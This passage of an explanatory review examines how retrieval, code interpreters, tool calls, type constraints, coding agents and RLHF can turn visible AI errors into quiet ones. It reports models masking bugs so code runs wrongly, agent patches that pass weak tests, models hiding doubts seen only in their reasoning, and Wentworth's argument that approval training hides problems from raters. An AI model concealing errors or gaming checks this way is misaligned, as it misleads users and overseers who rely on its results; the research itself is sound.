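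The legal comparison leaves a similar gap. For every 100 questions, GPT-4 gave 43 hallucinated answers and Lexis+ AI gave 17. If lawyers missed all 17, they would still miss fewer errors than with GPT-4 unless they caught more than 60% of GPT-4's. For the Westlaw tool, which gave 33 hallucinated answers, that threshold is only 23%.

Whether lawyers crossed these thresholds depends on how they check. A lawyer who reads every cited case and checks that it is still good law benefits from fewer errors of either kind. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will catch the GPT-4 errors that cite an invented case, but almost none of Westlaw's errors. If more than about a quarter of GPT-4's wrong answers cited an invented case, that lawyer would have missed more errors after switching to Westlaw's tool. The actual share can't be determined from Magesh and colleagues' labels.

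The closest thing to a direct test is a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarises. In the trial, 127 law students did legal tasks with or without an AI tool. The work of students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, contained hallucinations at roughly the same rate as work done without AI. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations into it. The students could check their work before handing it in, so they had missed these errors. The result counts against the idea that retrieval makes things worse overall. But the two tools also differ in other ways, and students in an experiment may check more carefully than lawyers with a deadline.

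GRAB-RAG shows that a misleading passage can turn a refusal into a wrong answer, but it does not measure how often real searches return such a passage. Setiawan cites an estimate that about a quarter of web search results contain conflicting information. A conflict gives the model at least some sign that something is wrong, and his test deliberately removed that sign.

Settling the question would require having the same readers check answers with and without retrieval, and counting the errors they catch in each. None of these studies did that. They support conversion in particular cases, but the total number of wrong answers mostly fell.

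### Helping models decline and readers check

The simplest remedy is to make a model decline whenever its documents are insufficient, but it would also lose many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' main tests, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions for which the documents were insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing.

Joren and colleagues developed a method they call guided abstention. A separate model classifies whether the context is sufficient, and the answering model estimates how likely its own answer is to be right. A simple statistical formula uses both to predict the risk that the answer is wrong, and the system declines to answer if that risk is above a chosen threshold. A hospital could set a stricter threshold than a creative-writing tool. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were correct was 2%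 to 10% higher than when using the model's confidence alone. The method made no difference for Gemma 2 on Musique, where the model was right so seldom that its confidence already predicted most errors.

The researchers tried to teach Mistral 7B to decline questions by training it on 2,000 examples, with a fifth of the answers changed to "I don't know". On Musique, its rate of declining instead fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

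Guided abstention would also do little about a misleading passage, since the context counts as sufficient. Setiawan tried instructions and two extra checks, with these average results:

| Method | Answered from a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about declining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to decline if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% |
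| Decline if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The checks against memory work by asking the model the same question without any passages. They prevent most of the wrong answers, but they also discard many correct ones, because small models remember few facts reliably. They also don't suit retrieval well, since its purpose is to supply facts the model doesn't have. Setiawan presents them as a diagnostic and does not recommend them for real products. He suggests comparing several independent sources instead, but has not tested this.

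UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes a new court rule that requires lawyers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The words "accurately cited" cover misgrounded citations. Courts can also make this checking easier. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a judge who warned a lawyer that the court would disregard any case citation that did not give the exact page. With a page number, a reader can compare the claim with a few paragraphs instead of a whole decision, but that page won't show whether a later decision overturned the case.

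## Models that use code interpreters and other tools

A search tool gives a language model documents to read, while other tools do part of the model's task. A code interpreter, for example, runs a program the model has written and returns the output, so the model does not have to do long calculations itself. This prevents many arithmetic errors, but the model still has to choose the right tool and judge what the tool's output establishes.

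### Competition mathematics with and without Python

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on the same competition problems with and without a Python interpreter. The researchers had GPT-5 search four collections for problems where code is useful but cannot supply a full solution, so that the model still has to make an argument. GPT-5 selected 1,679 problems. Its sorting was rough, and when two of the researchers labelled a sample themselves, both agreed with about three-quarters of its selections. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 of the problems and used most of the rest as training data for a remedy.

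The researchers measured how often each model gave the right final answer. For problems with a correct answer, they also measured the reasoning in three ways:

- **Pairwise wins.** GPT-5 read a model's two solutions to the same problem in random order. It scored both for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic, and picked the better one.
- **Missing steps.** GPT-5 compared each solution with a reference solution and listed the steps that were absent. This can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route.
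- **Step accuracy.** A smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, scored each step.

| Average of seven models | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Pairwise wins | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Reference steps missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Step accuracy | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The models gave more correct answers with Python, but their arguments were somewhat weaker. Arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly every model. The share of solutions with no errors fell.

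Individual models' results varied widely around the averages. With Python, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 45.1% to 64.4% correct, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse. The two models whose accuracy improved most were also exceptions to the pattern in pairwise wins. GPT-5 preferred the Python solutions in 58.6% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4 and 50.9% for o4-mini.

A model that solves more problems with Python probably solves some harder ones, and its arguments for those may be weaker for reasons unrelated to the tool. This could explain part of the change in missing steps and step accuracy, but it is less likely to explain the pairwise result, which compares two solutions to the same problem.

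The reliance on models as judges is a bigger weakness. GPT-5 selected the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models under test. The smaller model's step scores are also odd, because it gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% without Python and GPT-5 only 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. However, two of the researchers read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found that computation had replaced reasoning in 54% of them. This supports the automatic measures but is weak evidence of how common the fault is in ordinary solutions.

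### A search in place of a proof

One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two of them, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the numbers n to n + 5 and began with algebra. It took the case where the two largest numbers are multiplied together on the right. The other four can pair up in three ways, one of which gives:

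n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = (n + 4)(n + 5)

This simplifies to n² − 3n − 18 = 0, so n = 6, and indeed 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The other two ways give no whole-number solution.

That left all the cases with a different pair on the right. The model wrote a Python script that tried every pairing for each n up to some limit, rather than working through those cases. The script found two more sets, one starting at 1 and the other at 2. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and listed all three sets, which is the correct answer.

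Python improved the answer, because the algebra had found only one of the three sets. But a search up to a limit cannot rule out solutions beyond it, though a short inequality can. The left side is at least 2n² + 6n + 2, the lowest total that two of these products can have. The right side is at most (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. When n is above 6, the left side is larger, so there is no solution. Checking n from 1 to 6 by computer then completes the proof.

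A careful reader can spot this gap, because a proof does not "strongly suggest" its conclusion. o4-mini left a less obvious gap in another solution. The problem is to find the most squares a chess king can visit without repeating any, if it starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board and cannot move straight up or down. o4-mini correctly answered 43. It said that a sharper counting argument rules out longer paths, but it never gave the argument. It also suggested a computer search as one way to find a 43-square path.

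The missing argument is short. Every move takes the king to a neighbouring column, so the path alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns contain 21 squares, so a path that starts in column 1 can include at most 22 squares in odd columns, for a total of 43. A reader who doesn't try to reconstruct the argument could easily assume that o4-mini had it.

Python reduced wrong answers from about 62 to 57 per 100 problems, so it helps someone who needs only the number. But anyone who needs a proof has to read the whole solution, because both of these would pass a check of the final answer.

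Searching with code is often a sensible way to start. In one example from *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a model searched for solutions with code, noticed that they fell into regular families and then derived the general rule with algebra. Some tools also check the argument itself. In *FormalProofBench* (2026), models wrote graduate-level proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step and rejects a proof with a gap. The models that ran code more often tended to do better, though the correlation was modest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that reasoning got worse as models made more tool calls, but those calls ran Python, which does not check an argument for gaps.

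The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was an instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the usual Python ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% without Python. The second was further training on pairs of solutions with the same answer, to teach the model to prefer the one that relied less on code output. The judge preferred the resulting solutions in 58.2% of comparisons, accuracy rose to 27.6%, and missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Step accuracy fell with both remedies, so whether the solutions improved depends on which judge is right.

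### Tools that fail with and without an error message

The mathematics test rested on the assumption that the interpreter worked correctly. Kraishan tested six models with tool calls that failed, either with an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter) or by silently returning a wrong value. Each model attempted all 24 tasks twice under each of these four faults and twice with no fault, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt. In 226 of the 1,920 trials, the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool, so the analysis covers the other 1,694.

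Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit errors and 58.8% of the wrong values. They noticed the three kinds of explicit error at rates within half a percentage point of one another, even though the errors need different responses, such as a retry after a timeout or a new plan when a tool is missing. This suggests agents were mostly responding to the error message itself.

Kraishan also compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups completed the tasks about equally well. Much of the difference in noticing came from the Qwen pair, in which the reasoning model noticed faults 67.5% of the time and the ordinary model 84.0%. The difference in the DeepSeek pair could be due to chance,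 so these results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

Agents prompted to check every result noticed wrong values about as often as agents without that instruction (59.6% compared with 60.6%).

Suppose a developer adds software that hides tool errors from the agent, for instance by supplying the last stored price when a price service times out. If agents notice failures at the same rates as in these trials, they will miss more failures than before when more than about 21% of the hidden errors become wrong prices, and fewer when the share is below that.

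The 21% break-even share is less certain because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. It holds if agents were equally prone to false alarms in every kind of trial. But an agent that has just received an error message doesn't need to guess, so false alarms may be less common in those trials. If only the reactions to wrong values included false alarms, agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values, and the break-even share falls to about 15%.

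Agents also can't be expected to notice a wrong value when nothing contradicts it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tracked when contrary evidence reached the agent. In one of its test faults, an airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it as it was. The agent can discover this only by looking up the reservation again. In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in 17 runs, and afterwards in 27. Some of the wrong values that Kraishan's agents missed may also have been impossible to recognise at the time. Both kinds of failure are equally hard for a user to notice, but an agent that lacks evidence needs to look something up, and telling it to be more careful will not help.

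### Doubts that never reach the user

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with altered results from three tools: a web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. When the alterations were plausible, the models used the false content in 68% of cases for search, 40% for summaries and 36% for code. They often did so even when they could answer correctly without tools. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller test with search, stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 used the false content about half the time.

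Only 4.2% of the models' final answers that passed on false content from search or code included a warning. But two Qwen models often noted a problem in the reasoning they wrote before answering. When they passed on a false calculation, they had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, respectively, and had stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. Someone who can read the reasoning therefore has a good chance of catching an error that the answer alone gives no sign of.

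This may also help explain why the two studies disagree. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen models used false results less often with reasoning switched on. For the larger model, the rate for code fell from 38% to 19%. Kraishan judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote after the tool call, so a model that expressed doubt only in its private reasoning would have counted as missing the fault.

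The studies also found different effects from prompts. Yang and colleagues told models to investigate conflicting results with further tool calls. Averaged over six models, this only reduced the use of false code results from 40% to 30% and of false search results from 75% to 70%, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked. The instruction may have worked better than a general request to check because it told the models what to do about a conflict.

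The apparent source of a result also seems to matter. The same false calculations misled models in 40% of cases when the code tool returned them, but in only 2% when they appeared as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so trust in the tool may not fully explain the difference.

Checking helps only if the check can produce a different result. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) had agents analyse small tables while a program altered what their tools returned. In one task, it attached the highest revenue to the wrong store. The original table stayed intact, so agents could always look again. The altered results reduced three agent systems' success rates from 92–99% to 59–67%. Running the task a second time recovered many of the right answers when the program altered only the first result. When it could also alter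 later results, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Similarly, a faulty processor core that can decrypt its own bad encryption passes a test because the check shares the fault.

Software can also check the record of an agent's tool calls for failures. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test on agents that extract information from datasheets. The researchers planted 50 process faults, such as bypassing a tool the agent was meant to use, that left the answer looking correct. Scoring the answers flagged none of them, while a detector that read the record flagged all 50. But the detector only checks whether the agent used its tools, so an agent that used them on the wrong datasheet would pass.

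### When the agent makes the wrong call

A working tool can also return a useless result because the agent calls it incorrectly. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted such mistakes into agents' work and measured how many tasks the agents still completed. Leaving out a required value reduced the completion rate by 5.3 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and by only 0.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Supplying a wrong value reduced it by 13.6 and 13.0 points, respectively.

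A tool normally rejects a call with a missing value but answers one with a wrong value. An agent that asks for the weather on the wrong date gets a forecast for that date. The larger Qwen model recovered from missing values, which usually cause an error message, but did hardly any better with wrong ones. This resembles a composition shift, and it came from an increase in model size without any safety measure. The pattern is weaker elsewhere, and GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points from wrong values.

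### Fixes that moved the errors

Developers have several methods for stopping agents from choosing the wrong tool. Some retrain the model, and others adjust its internal activity while it runs. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five of these methods to two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5. They tuned each method on ordinary tool lists, then gave the models about 1,000 requests with the original list and with five altered versions that all still contained a suitable tool.

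In one example, a user wants the euro-dollar exchange rate on 1 January 2022. The right tool is originally called "currency_conversion.get_rate". In one altered list, it is called "fx_historical_lookup" but does exactly the same thing. The table gives the average effect of the fixes across all five methods and both models.

| Change to the tool list | Average change in error rate, in percentage points |
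|---|---|
| None (the setting used for tuning) | −8.0 |
| New tool name | +4.9 |
| New description | +2.3 |
| New argument names | −0.9 |
| All three of these | +4.2 |
| Similar-looking tools added | +3.1 |

Qi and colleagues report this as an 8.0-point fall in the error rate in the tuned setting and a 13.5-point rise across the other five. The second figure is a sum, so the rise averages 2.7 points per setting, and the mean error rate over all six settings went up by only about one point. If the five altered settings are equally common, these fixes reduce errors on average when more than about a quarter of the agent's calls are in the tuned setting.

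The fixes also caused new errors on similar requests. The researchers wrote 120 pairs of similar requests that needed different tools, such as converting 100 euros at the latest rate and finding the rate on a past date. When a fix corrected one request in a pair, the model began to get the other one wrong 37% to 50% of the time.

The cause seems to be that models have favourite tools. When the researchers removed the tool list and asked a model ten times which tool it would call, the most common name came up 61% to 78% of the time on average. The fixes strengthened these preferences, and those that strengthened them most also raised the average error rate most. This is only a correlation, but a further experiment supports the explanation. One fix pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. When the researchers removed the part of that push that matched the model's preferences,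 most of the improvement in the tuned setting remained and the extra errors elsewhere disappeared.

The moved errors are not necessarily harder for a user to notice. Qi and colleagues count calls to tools that don't exist together with calls to the wrong existing tool. A model that keeps using a tool's old name will normally get an error message. A list of similar-looking tools is more dangerous, because the model could give a forecast to a user who wanted a past exchange rate. The study does not separate the two kinds of error, so it does not show that easily noticed errors became harder to notice. It does show a detection problem for developers, who will see only the improvement if they test in the tuned setting.

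Newer models make fewer of these errors but are still sensitive to tool names. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the wrong tool for 3.9% of requests with the original list and 19.6% after the researchers renamed the right tool. They did not test any of the five fixes on that model. They tested two on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and both fixes again raised the average error rate.

The researchers' remedy, EscapeGuard, checks the model's internal activity for signs that its preferred tool conflicts with the list. When it finds them, it makes the model give more weight to the listed names and descriptions. This reduced errors in all six settings, and Llama's average error rate fell from 41.4% to 17.2%. However, the researchers designed both the remedy and the test, and EscapeGuard needs access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't usually have.

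Another method trained the models on tool lists with altered tool and argument names. This lowered the average error rate by more than 5 points, but errors rose by 3 to 5 points on lists with new descriptions or similar-looking tools, neither of which the training had covered. Training on more varied lists helped, but errors still shifted to the settings left out of training.

### Training that reduced errors caused by the tool

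Improving a model's tool use does not always change where its errors occur. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to answer questions about detailed images with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. The training rewarded right answers, with no separate reward for using the tool. The researchers tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points during training, so they could count the questions it got right only with the tool and those it got right only without it.

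A tool can cause a wrong answer even when the model never uses it, because the tool's description in the prompt can distract the model. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL answered 48.4% of questions correctly without the tool and 42.2% with it. As training went on, the tool caused fewer wrong answers in both Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. The share of questions where the tool corrected a wrong answer stopped growing in Qwen2.5-VL and shrank in Qwen3-VL, partly because the models needed less help. More than 70% of the measured change in performance also appeared when the models had no tool.

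Here, training reduced the errors that the tool caused, and accuracy rose both with and without the tool. Fixing one tool error therefore does not have to create another. But the models had the same tool with the same description throughout, so the study would not have revealed the kind of shift that Qi and colleagues found when they renamed tools.

The researchers also examined hard questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with the tool after training. In a sample of 100 where it had not zoomed in, they judged that it should have in 82. In another 99, it had zoomed in. It had enlarged the wrong part of the picture in 52 of these, which a user can see from the crop. In 37, it had enlarged the right part, with enough detail for a person to answer the question, so a user who checked only the crop would have found nothing wrong.

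## AI-written code that runs but is wrong

A program normally passes several checks before anyone relies on it. A compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, rejects programs that break the rules of the language. Developers then run the program, test it and read each other's code. The table orders faults by what usually exposes them first.

| What exposes the fault | Example |
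|---|---|
| The compiler | The program uses a function from a library it never imported |
| A crash | It asks for the eleventh item in a list of ten |
| A test with a known answer | It sorts a list of names but drops the duplicates |
| A reviewer who reads the code | It copies whatever a user types into a log, so an attacker can forge entries |
| Use in the field | It fails only for a customer whose password is a number |

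The last program may stop with a perfectly clear error message, but by then it is running on a customer's computer.

This Python program calculates the average discount in a shop's list of orders:

```python
import csv
orders = list(csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")))
total = 0
for order in orders:
    total += float(order["discount"])
print(total / len(orders))
```

If the file has no "discount" column, the fifth line stops the program with an error that names the column. A programmer who only wants the error to go away could replace `order["discount"]` with `order.get("discount", 0)`, which uses 0 when the column is missing. The program then prints 0.0, as it would for a shop that gave no discounts. Both versions pass any test that uses a file with the column. To catch the problem, someone has to test a file without the column or ask what the 0 is for.

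In a January 2026 article for IEEE Spectrum, Jamie Twiss, head of the analytics company Carrington Labs, described a small test. His program tried to add 1 to a column called "index_value" that did not exist. He gave the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. GPT-4 usually either pointed out that the column was probably missing or added code to report the problem. GPT-5 used the row number in place of the missing column every time, so the program ran and filled the new column with meaningless values.

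Ten out of ten is unlikely to be luck, but this was a single task, and Twiss both wrote it and judged the answers. The name "index_value" also makes the row number a fairly natural guess, and his ban on commentary discouraged responses from flagging it as one. Showing that newer models' code generally hides errors more often would take many more tasks.

### Two large studies of bugs

Gao, Tahir and colleagues first posted *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* in December 2025 and have since extended it to 126 studies, the latest from June 2026. Comparing OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, they concluded that low-level bugs decrease as models get stronger, while errors of logic and meaning become more prominent. Most types of bug were less frequent in GPT-4 than in its predecessors, except functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and system bugs such as misuse of memory.

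"More prominent" need not mean more numerous. Gao and colleagues mostly counted how many studies reported each type of bug (83% reported functional bugs and 48% syntax errors), so a study with one syntax error counts as much as a study with a thousand. They also note that newer models in a family typically produce fewer bugs overall, which fits a change in the mix of bugs. The survey can't resolve the question, because few of its studies covered the oldest models and its comparison stops at a 2024 model. It also leaves out research mainly about security, where many quiet faults occur.

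For *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), Nogueira, Vieira and Campos had seven models write solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, then classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. They excluded programs that ran too slowly or gave a wrong answer, since these produce no error message to classify. Their main counts therefore can't show whether these silent errors persist as compilation failures and crashes become less common.

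The number of easily detected errors varied widely between models. In C++, the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5 produced 2,486 compilation errors, more than half of them from missing imports. GPT-oss, a larger and more recent model, produced 102, only one of them from a missing import.

Nogueira and colleagues also showed six of the models their errors and let them try again, up to twice. Depending on the type of compilation error, the retries removed the error but left a program that still failed its tests in 54% to 84% of cases, and produced a correct program in only 5% to 15%. Of the programs that had crashed, 20% to 34% ran after the retries but gave wrong output, while at most about 10% became correct. The retries converted visible errors into failures that are harder to detect, and they resemble the most common way of fixing code, pasting the error message back into the chat. The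 contest's tests caught all of these wrong programs, but a user without tests would have seen only that the error was gone.

The programming language also affects which errors people notice. When a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, Rust's debug mode stops the program, while programs in C, C++ and Java normally continue with a wrong number. The researchers recorded 2,508 crashes from such overflows in Rust, compared with 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. Some of the difference may come from the models writing different code in each language. But many overflows in the other three languages probably went unrecorded, because the sample excluded programs that overflowed without crashing.

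### Forcing code to compile

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) reports a controlled experiment that shows more directly what happens when a safety measure removes compilation errors. The experiment used TypeScript, a language whose compiler checks types, for example whether a program supplies text where it needs a number. As a language model wrote code a few characters at a time, the researchers' software checked after each piece whether the program could still be completed without type errors. If it couldn't, the software rejected that piece and the model chose another.

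In one case, a small model was translating a Python program into TypeScript. The program splits a sentence into words, and the model called the "split" function without specifying where to split, which Python allows but TypeScript does not. The software made the model supply some text, and it correctly chose a space. A comma would also have passed the type checker, and the program would have compiled but given wrong answers.

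Six open models wrote 6,120 programs for two sets of short exercises. The constraint applied only to programs that had failed to compile, so any additional correct programs must come from that group. The totals below are calculated from the study's error counts and success rates.

| Result | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 540 | 211 |
| Compiles but fails its tests | 2,005 | 2,219 |
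| Passes its tests | 3,575 | 3,690 |

Compilation errors fell by 61%, while the number of correct programs rose by only 3%. Of the 329 programs that newly compiled, 115 were correct and 214 (65%) were wrong. The number of programs that compiled but were wrong therefore rose by about 11%, which a change in the mix of failures alone could not cause.

The share of newly compiling programs that were still wrong varied widely by model, from 84 of 99 for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest, to 6 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B, which had the highest success rate. A model that understands the exercise but gets a type wrong needs only a small correction, but without that understanding it will produce a program that compiles and is still wrong. Current models are much stronger than any of these six, so a smaller share of their newly compiling programs would probably be wrong.

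The compiler catches every compilation error, so the break-even conversion share is zero, as it was for computer memory that corrects errors instead of stopping. A developer who used every program that compiled would use 115 more correct programs and 214 more wrong ones. A developer who also ran the tests would reject all 214 wrong programs and keep the 115 correct ones. Some of the 214 may crash when they run, so they may not all be quiet failures.

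The constraint can also cause failures that are easier to notice, such as programs that are never finished. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, 2026) tested seven models with software that wrongly rejected some valid code, a flaw that is hard to avoid because real languages have so many features. The models did significantly better with no constraint. When the software blocked what they would normally write, they drifted into unusual code and often ran out of time, and the rate of correct programs fell by as much as 97%.

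### Coding agents and the tests they pass

Coding agents now do much of this checking themselves by running their code, reading the error messages and revising. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark that tests generated code for both function and security, reports that this process tends to fix missing imports, servers that will not start and network port conflicts. The agents missed most functional and security defects because their quick checks did not reveal them. For instance, an incomplete defence against an attack passes the agent's checks, so the agent has no reason to revise it.

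Running a project's existing tests helps only somewhat in detecting wrong code. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines 893 runs in which an agent using Qwen3.6-27B got a test to pass. It counts the agent's patch (its change to the code) as correct if it also passed hidden tests. When the agent had run the most relevant test file, 72% of patches were correct, compared with 60% when it had run other project tests or only its own script.

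The hidden tests can miss errors too. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and it counts a problem as solved if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran new, stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

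One of the problems required changing how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the correct patch converts it first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail for a password stored as a number.

Developers write a project's tests to confirm one particular fix, not to catch every wrong fix an agent might try. As agents improve, more of their patches pass, and the tests become less useful for telling right patches from wrong ones. But Yu and colleagues did not compare older and newer agents, so their figures don't show whether a growing share of passing patches is wrong.

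Security research does offer a comparison over time. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 119 short tasks to 32 models from seven families, covering three generations of each family. The task descriptions involved something risky, such as writing user input to a log, but did not mention security. The researchers ran each of the 380,800 programs twice, once to check that it worked and once against an attack.

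Each model family's newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than its first. The gap between working code and code that was also secure narrowed significantly in every family when models had either one attempt, 50 attempts, or both. No family closed the gap, and Google's newest model did not narrow it significantly with one attempt. So these security flaws mostly became less common, though functional tests still miss them.

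The averages don't show that the newest proprietary models brought back certain memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Most models also still wrote code that allowed log injection, where a user adds a false log entry by including a line break in the input. This fault is especially awkward because investigators may later rely on that log.

### Stronger tests and better reviewers

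Writing wrong code on purpose is the quickest way to find out what a test misses. Yu and colleagues first had a language model write tests for parts of the program that the patch affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and add a test to catch each one. The new tests strengthened the checks for half of the 500 problems. Models also helped decide which patches were wrong, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be of valid alternative fixes. The researchers tried to limit this by loosening any test that rejected a patch the models judged correct.

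The number of wrong patches found depends on how thoroughly someone looks for them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 effort that added tests to two versions of the benchmark and exposed 345 wrong patches. According to Yu and colleagues, that method strengthened only 10 of the 500 problems and lowered the top agent's score by one point, while their own method lowered it by 16.6 points. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that nearly all passing patches were correct, and a third attempt might well find more wrong ones.

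Some wrong patches are hard to exclude even after someone has found them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to repair the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. AI models from two families looked for wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and had to demonstrate each error with a short program. The researchers turned these programs into 493 new tests, which rejected 264 of 484 known wrong patches (55%). They could not add a test for 81 tasks, usually because every passing patch except the reference solution was wrong. Without a second correct patch to try a new test on, they could not tell whether it would also reject correct patches.

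That 55% may be too high, since the tests were developed from the same wrong patches they then rejected. The models also agreed that another 172 patches were wrong but could not produce a working demonstration of the error, so the researchers left those undecided.

A careful reader can find faults that automatic tools miss. De Moura and colleagues cite earlier work on code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In that work, the scanning tool CodeQL found a particular weakness in 18% of samples, while people who inspected the code found it in 74%. Those people knew which weakness each sample might contain, which an ordinary reviewer does not. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to fix and misunderstood requirements and forgotten edge cases among the hardest to diagnose.

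Reviewers may also check AI-written code less carefully than they should. De Moura and colleagues cite two studies. In one, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. In the other, novices overestimated how reliable AI output was and spent less time checking it. A program that compiles and passes its tests gives a reviewer little reason to doubt it, though neither study shows that confidence grows as the obvious bugs disappear.

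## Training language models on human approval

Developers can check a program by running tests, but they have no such test for most of what people ask a chatbot. So they train models on people's opinions, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Having people judge every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

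Raters can only penalise errors they notice. If they catch a type of error with probability d, an answer containing it wins approval with probability 1 − d, which is also a factor in the formula for missed failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters approve every right answer, catch 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and approve one refusal in ten. A model that can't work out the answer then wins approval 10% of the time by refusing, 20% with an obvious error and 70% with a subtle one. Training therefore pushes the model to give right answers when it can find them and subtly wrong ones when it can't.

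The reward model also makes mistakes of its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training can lead the language model to write kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the original ratings, where the reward model may be unreliable. The results include repetitive or very long answers that score well but that people dislike. These failures are easy to notice, unlike those that come from weaknesses the reward model shares with the people it imitates.

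### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that RLHF makes AI more dangerous. He compares it to a software executive paying developers for changes that reduce error messages on a dashboard and docking their pay for changes that increase them. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. Customers notice no difference at first, but the product probably gets worse over time as more faults go undetected.

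His argument has five steps:

1. Engineers usually make a technology work by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.
2. If this process is enough for advanced AI, humanity probably survives anyway, so safety work should focus on the cases where it fails.
3. People systematically overlook certain problems.
4. Training on human approval selects for those problems, even in weak models.
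5. RLHF therefore fixes some visible problems but hides the rest, and developers can't fix what they can't see.

He concludes that RLHF is "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods, because it makes a future catastrophe more likely to arrive without warning signs.

A commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing, when it could work to any degree. The commenter argued that RLHF both fixes and hides problems, so it might raise a project from just below the level needed for safety to just above it. Wentworth answered that companies will train away visible problems anyway because customers complain about them, so extra research on RLHF would rarely change whether a project reaches that level. He also said he was nearly certain that trial and error will fail for AI of human-level generality.

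The commenter is right about the logic. Wentworth's answer is a reason for safety researchers to work on something else, but it doesn't show that RLHF does more harm than good. Whether it does depends on the last three steps of his argument, which researchers can test.

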